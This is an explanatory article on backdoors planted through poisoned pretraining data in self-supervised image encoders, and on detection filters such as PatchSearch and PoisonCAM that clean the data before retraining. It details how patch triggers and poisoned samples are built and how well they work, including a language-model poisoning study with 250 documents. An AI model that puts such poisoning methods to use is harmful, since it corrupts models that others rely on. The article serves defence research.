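# Removing poisoned samples and retraining to restore a backdoored self-supervised model

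## How poisoned pretraining data plants a backdoor, and how recovery is measured

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The model behaves normally on all other inputs, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. An attacker can plant one by altering a small number of someone else's training samples. Models trained on data collected in bulk from the web are especially vulnerable, because nobody inspects most of that data. If the developer later finds the altered samples, deleting them does not remove the backdoor from a model already trained on them. The developer can train a new model on the remaining data, a remedy known as filter and retrain, or look for a method that takes less computation.

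### Learning without labels

Conventional image classifiers learn from pictures that people have labelled one by one. In self-supervised learning, the developer instead gives the network a task whose correct answer comes from the data itself. Nobody has to label the images, so enormous training sets become practical. For Meta's recent image model *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) started with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts and automatically selected 1.689 billion of them as the core of the training set.

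This training produces an encoder, a network that turns an image into a vector of numbers (its features). *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) describes the usual arrangement, in which a well-resourced company pretrains the encoder once and its customers build classifiers for their own tasks on top of it, using few or no labelled images.

Contrastive learning is a common way to pretrain an encoder, and SimCLR is a standard example. Take a batch of N images. SimCLR makes two altered copies, or views, of each one by random cropping, blurring and the like. Two views of the same image form a positive pair, and views of different images form negative pairs. A small extra network maps the features of each view to a vector z, and for a positive pair (i, j) the loss is

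$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

where sim is the cosine similarity, the sum runs over the other views in the batch, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss separates similar from dissimilar pairs. Training lowers this loss by pulling the two views of an image together and pushing other images away. Some related methods, such as BYOL, drop the negative pairs and only do the pulling. CLIP, OpenAI's image-text model, applies the contrastive idea to 400 million pictures with captions: each picture should lie close to its own caption and far from the other captions in the batch.

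The SimCLR loss uses no category names, yet pictures of similar things end up with similar features, so a simple classifier can do well on top of a good encoder. Researchers measure the quality of the features with a linear probe, in which they freeze the encoder and train a single linear layer on its output with a modest number of labelled images. Siméoni and colleagues still use this method to track the progress of their 7-billion-parameter model.

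### A patch on the pictures of one category

Checking a web-scale dataset by eye would take about as much work as labelling it, and self-supervised learning is meant to avoid that work. In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) showed what an attacker can do when the data goes unchecked. They used ImageNet-100, a random 100-category subset of the ImageNet photo collection with roughly 1,300 training images per category.

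The attacker picks a target category, such as Rottweilers, and a trigger, which in these experiments was a coloured 50-by-50-pixel square. The attacker pastes the square at a random position on half of the Rottweiler pictures, about 650, and leaves them where a data collector will pick them up. The victim pretrains an encoder on the whole collection in the usual way. Someone then trains a linear classifier on the encoder's features, using only clean labelled images. The classifier performs well on ordinary photographs, but when the attacker pastes the square onto a picture of something else, it often labels the picture "Rottweiler".

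The classifier itself has not been tampered with, but it inherits the fault because the encoder now places triggered images close to the target category. When Saha and colleagues plotted the features in two dimensions, patched images clustered around the target category in the backdoored encoder and were scattered in the clean one. Over ten pairings of category and trigger, the average number of patched test images wrongly assigned to the target, out of 4,950, rose from 15 to 1,442 with BYOL and from 23 to 461 with MoCo v2, a contrastive method. The BYOL figure varied widely between pairings and was 289 for one and 3,682 for another.

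Saha and colleagues propose that the encoder learns the link because the square hardly changes between two views of an image, which makes it an easy feature for matching them, and that the encoder absorbs it as part of the context of the only category where it occurs. Another possible explanation is that random cropping sometimes leaves the square in only one view, so that training pulls the features of the square towards those of the dog. If so, letting the square into only one of the two views should raise the MoCo v2 count, but when Saha and colleagues tested this, the count fell from 461 to 52.

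Two of their other results fit this account. When they added the square to 6,500 images regardless of category, MoCo v2's accuracy on patched images fell by about five points. The targeted attack had caused roughly the same drop with a tenth as many poisoned images. The attack also barely worked on Jigsaw and RotNet, two older methods that do not match views. This second result is weaker support, because those encoders were poor in general, with about 20% accuracy on ordinary images against about 60% for BYOL. Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023) later found, in *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, that early in BYOL training the backdoor grows stronger as the encoder improves, so a weak encoder may resist the attack because it has learned little.

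The attack also worked in *DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026), which used 650 poisoned images, a different pretraining method and the lorikeet as target. There, 51.2% of triggered images were classified as lorikeets. Image-text models are vulnerable to a version in which the attacker also rewrites the caption to name the target. With 500 such image-caption pairs aimed at "banana", Chen and colleagues reached a success rate of 95.2%.

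### Who knows and controls what

Saha and colleagues assume an attacker who controls some of the data but has no role in training. The attacker doesn't need to know the network's architecture or settings, and chooses the trigger and the target and keeps both secret.

In the setting that Tejankar and colleagues adopt, the defender holds the full dataset and runs the training, but does not know the trigger or the target category, has no labels, and has no set of images known to be clean. These conditions rule out many defences from supervised learning. Activation clustering, for instance, needs labels because it splits the images of each class into two groups and treats a lopsided split as a sign of poison.

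Some attackers edit an encoder's weights directly instead of poisoning its training data. Jia and colleagues' BadEncoder attack uses gradient descent to adjust a clean encoder, aiming to give triggered images features like those of a few reference pictures of the target class while preserving the features of clean images. The attacker could be the company that supplies the encoder, or a third party who downloads a clean one and republishes an altered copy. In one test, they altered an encoder pretrained on small everyday photographs, and a traffic-sign classifier built on it assigned 99% of triggered images to the target class.

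When an attacker tampers with the model's weights directly, the defender has no poisoned samples to find. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, note that weight tampering bypasses data cleaning and may leave no clear sign in the training data, so they recommend provenance controls and integrity checks on the model file instead. Filtering and retraining therefore addresses only data poisoning. It also requires access to the training data, and Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Platonic Defense* that people who use a pretrained encoder typically have access to neither the pretraining data nor the training procedure.

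### The measures

Tejankar and colleagues' experiments on ImageNet-100 illustrate each measure. The training set has about 127,000 images. The validation set, which serves as the test set, has 5,000 images, 50 for each of the 100 categories. They train the linear probe on a random 1% of the training images, all clean and labeled.

**Poison rate** is the share of the training set that the attacker has altered. Here, poisoning 650 of the 127,000 images gives a rate of about 0.5%, and poisoning every image in the target category gives 1%. Saha and colleagues found that the attack on MoCo v2 weakened as the rate fell and had almost no effect at 0.05%, or around 65 images.

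Applying such a threshold to larger datasets is risky. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using more text for the larger ones. In these experiments, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training text. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, while 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

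The evidence on image encoders is more limited and less consistent. Saha and colleagues also attacked the full 1,000-category ImageNet, poisoning all of the roughly 1,300 Rottweiler pictures, or 0.1% of the dataset. The number of patched validation images classified as "Rottweiler" rose from 52 to 1,013, only about 2% of those that could have been misclassified that way. The effect was weaker than that of 650 poisoned images on ImageNet-100, although many of the other errors were misclassifications as related breeds such as the Doberman.

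**Clean accuracy** is the share of ordinary test images that the downstream classifier labels correctly. **Patched accuracy** is the share it assigns their true labels after the experimenter pastes the trigger onto every test image.

**Attack success rate** is the share of triggered images from other categories that the classifier assigns to the target. With 99 other categories of 50 images each, the most false positives an attack can produce is 4,950, so

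$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{false positives}}{4950} \times 100\%$$

Abbasi and colleagues give a general formula that averages over all test images. Excluding images of the target class is stricter, because labeling a Rottweiler "Rottweiler" is correct and not a success for the attacker.

**Recall** is the share of all poisoned samples that the filter removes, and **precision** is the share of removed samples that were poisoned. If a filter discards 1,300 images, including 637 of the 650 poisoned ones, its recall is 98% and its precision is 49%. The other 663 discarded images are clean and make up about half a percent of the dataset.

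Recall matters more for removing the backdoor, and because the attack weakens at low poisoning rates, those results suggest how much recall a defender needs. At 90% recall, 65 of the 650 poisoned samples would remain, about the number at which the MoCo v2 attack had almost disappeared. This is a rough guide at best, because other pretraining methods learn the backdoor much more readily than MoCo v2 did.

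### Two things to restore

Tejankar and colleagues report the following averages over ten target categories. They pretrained the encoder, a mid-sized image transformer called ViT-B, with a later version of MoCo. The last row adds i-CutMix, a training method that pastes a crop of one image into another.

| Encoder | Clean accuracy | Patched accuracy | False positives on patched images | Attack success rate |
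|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 70.5% | 64.6% | 27 | 0.5% |
| Backdoored, 0.5% poison | 70.6% | 46.9% | 1,709 | 34.5% |
| Backdoored, 1% poison | 70.7% | 37.7% | 2,536 | 51.2% |
| Clean, with i-CutMix | 75.6% | 74.4% | 15 | 0.3% |

The backdoored encoder is as accurate as the clean one on ordinary images, at 70.6% against 70.5%, so a defence has no accuracy to restore on those images. "Restoring clean performance" therefore covers two separate goals, and a defence can meet one without the other. It must bring accuracy on triggered images back up and keep accuracy on ordinary images from falling.

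The target for patched accuracy is 64.6%, because the square covers about 5% of the picture and lowers accuracy from 70.5% to 64.6% even for an encoder trained without it. The backdoor causes the further drop to 46.9%, so a defender who keeps the same training recipe has 17.7 points to recover. The attack success rate should fall to about 0.5% rather than zero, since a clean classifier also occasionally mistakes a patched image for the target category.

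That ceiling depends on the training recipe. A clean encoder trained with i-CutMix reaches 74.4% on patched images, ten points above a clean encoder trained without it. Comparing a defended encoder with a clean one therefore requires training both the same way. Otherwise, an improvement from the recipe will look like the removal of a backdoor.

Attack success rate and patched accuracy also measure different damage. At 0.5% poison, the backdoor adds about 1,680 false positives but only about 885 wrong answers among the 5,000 patched images. Nearly half of the added false positives don't increase the total number of errors, because the clean encoder would have made about as many other mistakes on patched images. A defense can block most of the attack and still leave most answers wrong. Chen and colleagues' *DEFUSE* includes a test-time method that replaces each incoming image with a regenerated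 version. On the poisoned image-text model, it cut the attack success rate from 95.2% to 8.0%, but accuracy on triggered images reached only 22.0%, far below the model's 62.9% on clean ones.

### Why deletion is not enough

Deleting the 650 poisoned images from the dataset doesn't change the encoder's weights, and further training on clean data doesn't reliably remove the backdoor. Souly and colleagues took a partly trained language model with 6.9 billion parameters, taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger, and then trained it on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned data into the earlier training.

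Clean downstream data helps more but doesn't remove the backdoor. When Tejankar and colleagues fine-tuned the whole ImageNet-100 encoder on clean labelled images, instead of training only a linear layer on top, false positives on patched images fell from 1,709 to 686, compared with 18 for the same fine-tuned model on images without the patch.

The defender can choose among three approaches. Filter and retrain uses a filter such as Tejankar and colleagues' PatchSearch to find suspect images, deletes them, and pretrains a new encoder on the rest. Encoder repair tries to remove the backdoor while keeping what the old encoder has learned, as Saha and colleagues did by distilling the encoder into a new network on trusted clean images. Robust training leaves the poisoned images in the dataset and changes the training method, for instance by adding i-CutMix, to keep the encoder from learning the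 backdoor. If the encoder is already backdoored, robust training, like filter and retrain, requires pretraining again from the start.

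## The case for removing suspect samples and training again

Filter and retrain fixes the dataset instead of the trained encoder. If the defender removes all the poisoned images, a new encoder trained from random weights on the rest cannot learn the trigger, and the defender doesn't have to locate the backdoor in the old encoder's weights. Abbasi and colleagues call this kind of dataset cleaning a dominant strategy among defences that act before training. The hard part is finding a few hundred poisoned images among 127,000 without labels or a description of the trigger.

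### What a filter gives the defender

Tejankar and colleagues designed PatchSearch for a defender who has only the suspect dataset. Other defences need more, such as Saha and colleagues' distillation method, which requires a large set of trusted images. Tejankar and colleagues object that such images are hard to obtain and may carry biases from their sources into the defended encoder.

Some filters also need clean data. *ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) starts from a small set of clean, unlabelled images. It trains a detection model to have a low loss on the clean set and a high loss on the whole dataset. These objectives cancel out for ordinary images, but poisoned images have no counterpart in the clean set, so they end up with a high loss. Pan and colleagues suggest assembling the clean set by manual inspection or automatic screening. PatchSearch needs no clean data, which is a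 big advantage over distillation but a smaller one over ASSET, because assembling ASSET's clean set takes far less work than collecting enough trusted images to distil an encoder.

A filtered dataset also remains useful after the defender has discarded the model that helped to filter it. The final encoder can have a different architecture and training method. Tejankar and colleagues filtered the data with a vision transformer, then trained ResNet-18, a smaller convolutional network, on what was left. Robust training doesn't produce a reusable dataset, so the defender must apply it again in every training run.

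Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) make the same argument for image-text data in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*. Their claim that detection can clean a large dataset "once and for all" is a little too strong. As they note, curators of web-scale datasets usually keep only a list of links to the images, and an attacker can buy expired domains and change what those links return. Filtering covers only the copy of the data that the defender examined, so a developer who downloads the images again later has to filter them again.

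A person can look through the deleted images for evidence of an attack. Several hundred dogs with the same coloured square, for example, would confirm the attack and reveal both the trigger and the target category. Tejankar and colleagues note that i-CutMix, by contrast, weakens a backdoor without showing whether there was one. They add that some applications need to trace poisoned samples to their source, and for web data an investigator can start from the stored links. Inspection can also reveal faults that no attacker planted. Huang and colleagues used an outlier detector to find an unintentional backdoor in CC3M, a public dataset of captioned web images, and showed that a popular open-source model had learned it.

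Retraining produces a general-purpose encoder that can serve every downstream task. Fine-tuning the old encoder on clean labelled images weakens the backdoor, but Tejankar and colleagues point out that the developer must then store separate weights for each task, and that some tasks have too few labelled images for fine-tuning to work. Because the new encoder is trained from scratch without the deleted images, any backdoor in it must come from poisoned images that the filter missed.

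Some theory supports putting detection first. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) prove that, under certain assumptions, identifying the marked examples in a training set is nearly equivalent to learning an accurate classifier without the backdoor. Huang and colleagues cite this result in favour of detection, but it offers limited help here. The proof concerns labelled data with two classes, where the attacker marks an example and gives it the wrong label, whereas Saha and colleagues' attacker works without labels and puts the square on real Rottweilers. The equivalence also gives no reason to prefer deletion to robust training, because it implies that a successful robust training method has in effect solved the detection problem too.

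In *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*, Gupta and Passerone (2026) want developers to check a dataset before they train any large model on it. PatchSearch doesn't quite fit that plan because the defender must first train an encoder on the suspect data, which Gupta and Passerone list among its limitations.

### Using the backdoored encoder as a detector

That first encoder makes detection possible, because the trigger has a strong, measurable effect on a backdoored encoder's features and the defender can look for small patches that have such an effect. Filters built for labelled data are a poor substitute. When Pan and colleagues adapted several to unlabelled data, each found less than 26% of the poison on average. PatchSearch remains a standard reference for the problem, and *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) cites it as the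 corresponding defence.

PatchSearch begins with ordinary pretraining on all the data, including the poisoned samples. The defender then runs every training image through the encoder and groups the resulting features with k-means. This algorithm places a fixed number of centres among the feature vectors, assigns each image to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. Tejankar and colleagues use 1,000 centres for their 100 categories, which gives about 127 images per cluster. A backdoored encoder places triggered images close together because they share the trigger, so they should fall into a few clusters.

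The clusters take the place of the missing labels. A linear classifier holds one weight vector per category and scores an image by comparing its features with each vector. PatchSearch uses the cluster centres as the weight vectors. For an image x with features f(x) and a cluster c with centre μ, the score is the cosine similarity

$$y^c = \frac{f(x)\cdot\mu_c}{\lVert f(x)\rVert\,\lVert\mu_c\rVert}$$

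With a score in hand, the defender can work out which part of the picture is responsible for it. PatchSearch does this with Grad-CAM, a method that Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, developed to show which regions of an image matter for a network's output. The later layers of an image network contain feature maps. Each map is a coarse grid of numbers that responds to some visual pattern and preserves its rough position. Grad-CAM first measures how much each map A^k influences the score, by averaging the gradient over the Z positions in the grid:

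$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

It then adds the maps together, weighted by their influence, and sets negative values to zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

The result is a heat map of the regions that raise the score. Selvaraju and colleagues set negative values to zero because those regions probably belong to other categories. In Grad-CAM, y can be any differentiable quantity, not only a class score, so it can be an image's similarity to its own cluster centre.

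PatchSearch cuts out the square window where the heat map is highest and treats it as a candidate trigger. The default window is 60 pixels wide, slightly wider than the 50-pixel trigger in the experiments. On a poisoned image, the window should contain the trigger, because the trigger put the image in its cluster. But clean images also have a peak in their heat maps, perhaps at a dog's face, so PatchSearch gets a candidate from every image.

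To tell the two apart, PatchSearch pastes each candidate onto 1,000 other images and looks at where they go. These test images come from the same unlabelled dataset. Tejankar and colleagues choose the ones closest to their cluster centres, since they are the hardest to move, and accept that a few may be poisoned. The poison score of an image is the number of test images that switch to its cluster when they receive its patch:

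$$s(x_i) = \#\{x \in X^f : c(x) \neq c(x_i),\ c(x \oplus t_i) = c(x_i)\}$$

Here X^f is the set of test images, c(x) is the cluster of image x, t_i is the candidate patch from image x_i, and x ⊕ t_i is the test image with the patch pasted on. In Tejankar and colleagues' example, the candidate patch comes from an image in cluster 2, and the three test images start in clusters 1, 3 and 4. Pasting the patch moves the images from clusters 1 and 4 into cluster 2 and leaves the other in cluster 3, so the score is 2.

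The test needs a reasonable number of images. In Tejankar and colleagues' experiments with the ambulance as target, 80% of the 20 highest-scoring images were poisoned, whether the test used 1,000 images or 316. With only 10 test images, the figure was 5%.

Scoring all 127,000 training images this way would waste effort, because only about 650 are poisoned. PatchSearch instead samples two random images from each cluster, gives the cluster the highest score found in it, and drops the 25% of clusters with the lowest scores. It repeats this on the surviving clusters until none are left. The first round scores 2,000 images, the next 1,500, the next 1,125, and the total comes to about

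$$2000\,(1 + 0.75 + 0.75^2 + \dots) = \frac{2000}{1 - 0.75} = 8000$$

or 6% of the dataset. The saving carries some risk. If a third of the images in a cluster were poisoned, two random draws would both miss the poison 44% of the time, and the cluster might drop out early. Slower pruning helps. For the ambulance, removing 17% of clusters per round instead of 25% raised the share of poisoned images in the top 20 from 80% to 100%, at the price of scoring 9.4% of the dataset.

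### From twenty patches to a filter

The search ranks images but never scores 94% of the dataset, so many poisoned images may have no rank. This is one obstacle to deleting images from the top of the ranking downwards.

Scoring every image doesn't fix this. Tejankar and colleagues found that for some target categories, the ranking could reach high recall only at poor precision. Precision drops quickly even near the top of the list. In the standard test with the ViT-B encoder and 0.5% poison, all of the first 10 images were poisoned, but only 73.5% of the first 100 were.

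A likely reason is that the poison score measures the influence of one patch. If Grad-CAM puts the window in the wrong place, a poisoned image gets a low score. Clean patches can also be influential. When Tejankar and colleagues ran the scoring on a clean encoder, they found that patches from ordinary training images pulled other pictures into their clusters too, though i-CutMix reduced this effect considerably.

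PatchSearch therefore uses the ranking only to collect examples of the trigger. It takes the patches from the top 20 images and trains a second network, the poison classifier, to recognise them. For training, each image in the dataset is a negative example, and a copy with one of the 20 patches pasted at a random position is a positive one. The patches range from 20 to 80 pixels so that the classifier doesn't depend on seeing the trigger at one scale.

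The classifier learns what the trigger looks like, so it does not depend on the clusters or the heat maps. It can flag a poisoned image that the search never scored, or one where Grad-CAM highlighted the wrong region.

The negative examples contain a mistake, however. Some of the supposedly clean images are the very poison that the defender is looking for, and a classifier trained for long enough would learn to call them clean. Tejankar and colleagues take several precautions:

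- They leave the 10% of images with the highest poison scores out of the classifier's training data.
- They distort the training images heavily, which makes individual images harder to memorise.
- They stop training early. Deciding when to stop normally takes validation data with known answers, which the defender lacks, so they use the top-ranked images as stand-ins for poison and the bottom-ranked ones as stand-ins for clean data.
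- They train five classifiers and average the predictions.

The defender then runs the classifier over the whole dataset, deletes every image it flags, and pretrains the final encoder from scratch. In Tejankar and colleagues' main tests, the classifier caught at least 98% of the poisoned images, and roughly half of the images it flagged were clean. They accept that loss because deleting a few clean images did the final encoder little harm.

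The classifier isn't always necessary. Tejankar and colleagues also tested PatchSearch on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten categories, with an 8-pixel trigger and airplane as the target. Deleting the 10% of clusters with the highest scores removed every poisoned image. This filter is crude, but it was enough here because the poisoned images were so tightly clustered.

### PoisonCAM: finding the patch by hiding it

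Every step after the first heat map depends on the window covering the trigger. Qian, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking*, consider this the weak point of PatchSearch. When they ran its published code, Grad-CAM often highlighted scattered and irrelevant parts of the image, and the search found the trigger far less often than Tejankar and colleagues had reported. PoisonCAM, the method Qian, Xue and colleagues propose, replaces Grad-CAM with a series of masks and keeps the rest of the pipeline almost unchanged.

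If the trigger put an image in its cluster, covering the trigger should move the image out. For this to happen, the triggered Rottweilers need a separate cluster from the ordinary Rottweilers. With 1,000 clusters for 100 categories, there is room for one. Qian and colleagues varied the number of clusters from 100 to 2,000 and found that detection improved at first and then levelled off.

PoisonCAM makes 256 copies of each image it examines and blacks out a 60-by-60-pixel window at a random position in each. A window that runs over one edge of the picture continues at the opposite edge. The encoder and the k-means centres then give each copy j a cluster, η_j, and a distance to the centre of that cluster, d_j. Since the trigger is small, most masks miss it and most copies stay in the same cluster, η*. PoisonCAM takes the smallest and largest of the 256 distances, d_min and d_max, and uses them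 to rescale every distance to between 0 and 1,

$$\tilde{d}_j = \frac{d_j - d_{\min}}{d_{\max} - d_{\min}}$$

and gives each mask an outlier score:

$$a_j = \begin{cases} \tilde{d}_j & \text{if } \eta_j = \eta^* \\ 1 & \text{if } \eta_j \neq \eta^* \end{cases}$$

A mask that moves the image to another cluster gets the full score of 1. A mask that leaves it in place gets a score that grows with the distance from the centre, on the assumption that hiding part of the trigger pushes the image outwards. The attention map combines the masks:

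$$A = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{256} m_j\, a_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{256} m_j}$$

Here m_j is a grid with a 1 at every pixel that mask j hides and a 0 elsewhere, and the division is pixel by pixel. So the value of A at a pixel is the average outlier score of the masks that hide it.

An example with invented numbers shows how the average singles out the trigger. A poisoned picture has six vertical strips, with the trigger in strip 3, and each of six masks hides two neighbouring strips. Without a mask, the picture belongs to cluster 7, which contains the triggered dogs. Cluster 41 contains ordinary Rottweilers.

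| Strips hidden | Cluster | Distance to centre | Outlier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 7 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 2 and 3 | 41 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | 41 | 0.45 | 1 |
| 4 and 5 | 7 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| 5 and 6 | 7 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 6 and 1 | 7 | 0.31 | 0.05 |

Four of the six copies stay in cluster 7, so η* is cluster 7. The mask over strips 2 and 3 covers the trigger, and the encoder places that copy with the ordinary dogs in cluster 41. This mask alone would make strips 2 and 3 equally suspect, but the mask over strips 1 and 2 had little effect, which lowers strip 2's average to 0.55. Strip 4 averages 0.60 because one of its masks also had little effect. Both masks over strip 3 moved the picture out of cluster 7, so its average stays at 1. The remaining strips average 0.10 or below. The two-strip window with the highest total covers strips 3 and 4 and contains the trigger.

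A random mask seldom covers the whole trigger. In a 224-by-224-pixel picture, a 60-pixel window completely hides a 50-pixel square from only 121 of the 50,176 possible positions, so on average fewer than one of the 256 masks hides it all. About 60 masks hide some part of the square. The map depends mostly on these partial overlaps, either because losing part of the square is enough to change the cluster or because it shifts the distance.

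Qian and colleagues also tried masks that hid only half the pixels in the window, in a checkerboard or at random, hoping to break up the trigger while keeping more of the picture. Hiding the full window worked better. Accuracy rose with the number of masks and then levelled off, while the running time kept growing.

Selvaraju and colleagues had considered methods that cover parts of the image. For a picture of a cat and a dog, this gave a map very similar to Grad-CAM's, but they preferred Grad-CAM because it needs only one forward and one partial backward pass through the network. PoisonCAM needs 256 forward passes per image. The extra computation is justified only if Grad-CAM is unreliable on backdoored encoders. Qian and colleagues' main evidence for this is the poor results they got with it.

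PoisonCAM then continues much as PatchSearch does, with the same flip test, the same pruning of a quarter of the clusters per round, and a classifier trained on the top 20 patches. One small difference is that its poison score counts every test image that changes cluster, whichever cluster it moves to. Another is that it scores a cluster by summing the scores of its sampled images, while PatchSearch takes the maximum. A cluster therefore scores highest in PoisonCAM when both samples are suspicious, whereas in PatchSearch one suspicious image can keep a cluster in the search.

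### Choosing the window without knowing the trigger

Both methods require the defender to choose a window size without knowing how large the trigger is. A 10-pixel window would hold at most 4% of a 50-pixel square trigger, probably too little to move any test image. A 200-pixel window covers 80% of the picture, so pasting it onto a test image nearly replaces that image, whether or not the window contains a trigger. In either case, poisoned and clean candidates get similar scores.

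When the window is the right size, a few candidates score much higher than the rest. Tejankar and colleagues therefore compute the poison scores for a range of window sizes and pick the size with the highest relative standard deviation (the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean).

Dividing the standard deviation by the mean matters because larger patches generally move more test images, which raises all the scores and their spread. Suppose that with a 60-pixel window, eight candidates score 20 and two score 700. The mean is 156, the standard deviation is 272, and the ratio is 1.74. With a 180-pixel window, five candidates score 300 and five score 900. The standard deviation rises to 300, but the mean is 600, so the ratio is only 0.5. Choosing the window with the highest ratio correctly gives the smaller one, whereas using the standard deviation alone would give the larger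 one.

Tejankar and colleagues tried window sizes from 10 to 200 pixels. In every setting they plotted, the window with the highest ratio also had the largest share of poisoned images in its top 20, and the best sizes were near the trigger's true size of 50 pixels. They repeated the search with triggers enlarged to 75 and 100 pixels, and the defence still worked. This is encouraging for a defender who knows only that the trigger is a patch.

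The evidence for PoisonCAM is thinner on this point. Qian and colleagues tested windows of 40 to 80 pixels against a 50-pixel trigger and chose 60 because it performed well. Recall changed little across that range, but precision rose and then fell. A real defender wouldn't know to look between 40 and 80 pixels and couldn't measure precision. The defender could use the ratio here too, since PoisonCAM also produces poison scores, but would have to repeat the masking at each window size.

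### Choosing a model that is easy to backdoor

The detection model should learn the backdoor well, which is the opposite of what the developer wants from the final encoder. If the trigger barely affects the features, triggered images don't cluster together, and pasting a trigger onto a test image doesn't move it. Tejankar and colleagues compared four detection models, with the following averages over ten target categories:

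| Detection model | Poison rate | Attack success rate | Poisoned images in top 20 | Poisoned images in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, BYOL | 0.5% | 42.0% | 99.5% | 84.0% |
| ResNet-18, MoCo v2 | 0.5% | 14.2% | 52.5% | 30.9% |
| ViT-B, MoCo v3 | 0.5% | 34.5% | 96.5% | 73.5% |
| ViT-B, MoCo v3 | 1.0% | 51.2% | 97.5% | 77.3% |

The search did badly only with MoCo v2, where the attack was weakest. About half of the top 20 patches were clean, so a poison classifier trained on them would learn to flag ordinary image content. A backdoor that works 14% of the time is still a serious fault, so a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a dataset is clean, unless the defender knows that the detection model is easily backdoored.

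Tejankar and colleagues avoided this by using separate models for detection and for the final encoder. They searched for poisoned samples with ViT-B and MoCo v3, deleted what they found, and trained the MoCo v2 encoder on the remaining data. They left i-CutMix out of every detection model because it suppresses the backdoor, which the search relies on, and added it only when training the final encoder.

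The detection model doesn't need to be a good encoder, and both teams suggest that the defender could stop training it early, once the attack is about as strong as it will be in the finished model. Their measurements show that the right moment would be hard to pick. In Tejankar and colleagues' BYOL run with the Rottweiler as target, false positives on patched images had reached 3,145 by epoch 60 of 200, but fell to 1,927 by the end. For the ambulance, the count rose from 285 at epoch 60 to 896 at the end. Qian and colleagues found a similar contrast with ViT-B. The laptop backdoor had 2,390 false positives at epoch 60 and 2,593 at the end, while the goose backdoor had 566 and 1,758.

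The right stopping point thus depends on the trigger and the target category, neither of which the defender knows. Counting false positives on patched images requires a copy of the trigger, so the defender can't use that count to track the backdoor during training and stop when it is strong enough. Stopping at epoch 60 would have been safe for the Rottweiler and the laptop, but the search would have had a much weaker signal for the ambulance and the goose.

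## The case for repairing the trained encoder

PatchSearch requires two pretraining runs, one for the detection model and one for the final encoder. Pretraining is the most computationally intensive stage of self-supervised learning, since the classifier built on top may be a single linear layer. In *SSLDefender*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues accept that retraining is the most direct way to remove the influence of bad data, but they consider it too computationally demanding for encoders that need large unlabelled datasets. On CIFAR-10, they measured 1,601 seconds for retraining and 174 for their repair method. Both timings cover 100 epochs, but their stated settings call for 500 epochs of repair, so the real time saving may be smaller.

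Many people who use an encoder have only its weights, so they cannot retrain it. *SSL-Cleanse* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2023) presents a defence for this situation, in which the defender has the encoder and a modest set of unlabelled images. If the attacker tampered with the weights directly, as in BadEncoder, even the original developer has no poisoned images to filter out. A user could download another encoder to replace the suspect one, but would then have to decide whether to trust the replacement.

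Unlike PatchSearch, most repair methods need clean images. Researchers usually take these from the pretraining dataset, so a user who has only the weights would have to find a substitute.

### Fine-tuning

The simplest repair is to continue training the encoder on clean data to try to remove the backdoor. Tejankar and colleagues did this with labelled images. Accuracy on patched images rose from 46.9% to 63.3%, close to the 64.6% of a clean encoder under a linear probe, and accuracy on clean images rose from 70.6% to 72.2%. The attack still produced 686 false positives. A higher learning rate would erase more of the backdoor, but Tejankar and colleagues warn that it would also erase useful pretraining and overfit the encoder to the downstream task.

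Fine-tuning without labels avoids tying the encoder to a single task, but published results differ on how much it reduces accuracy. Two teams attacked a CIFAR-10 encoder with BadEncoder, fine-tuned it on a small clean set, and tested it on GTSRB, a dataset of 43 kinds of traffic sign. Han, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders*, found that accuracy fell from 83.4% to 77.0% and attack success from 99.1% to 5.0%. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 82.0% to 44.8% and attack success from 98.8% to 0.1%.

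The second team probably fine-tuned more aggressively, which would explain why both figures fell further. Both teams compare their own methods against fine-tuning, so how much better a new method looks can depend on how they tuned that baseline.

### Distillation

Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the behaviour of another, the teacher. Defenders use it on the assumption that a backdoor stays inactive on clean images. A student trained only on such images should therefore copy the teacher's useful behaviour without the backdoor.

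Saha and colleagues' version needed a lot of trusted data. According to figures Tejankar and colleagues reproduce, clean accuracy fell from 50.1% to 44.6% when the trusted images amounted to 25% of the training set, and to 32.1% when they amounted to 5%.

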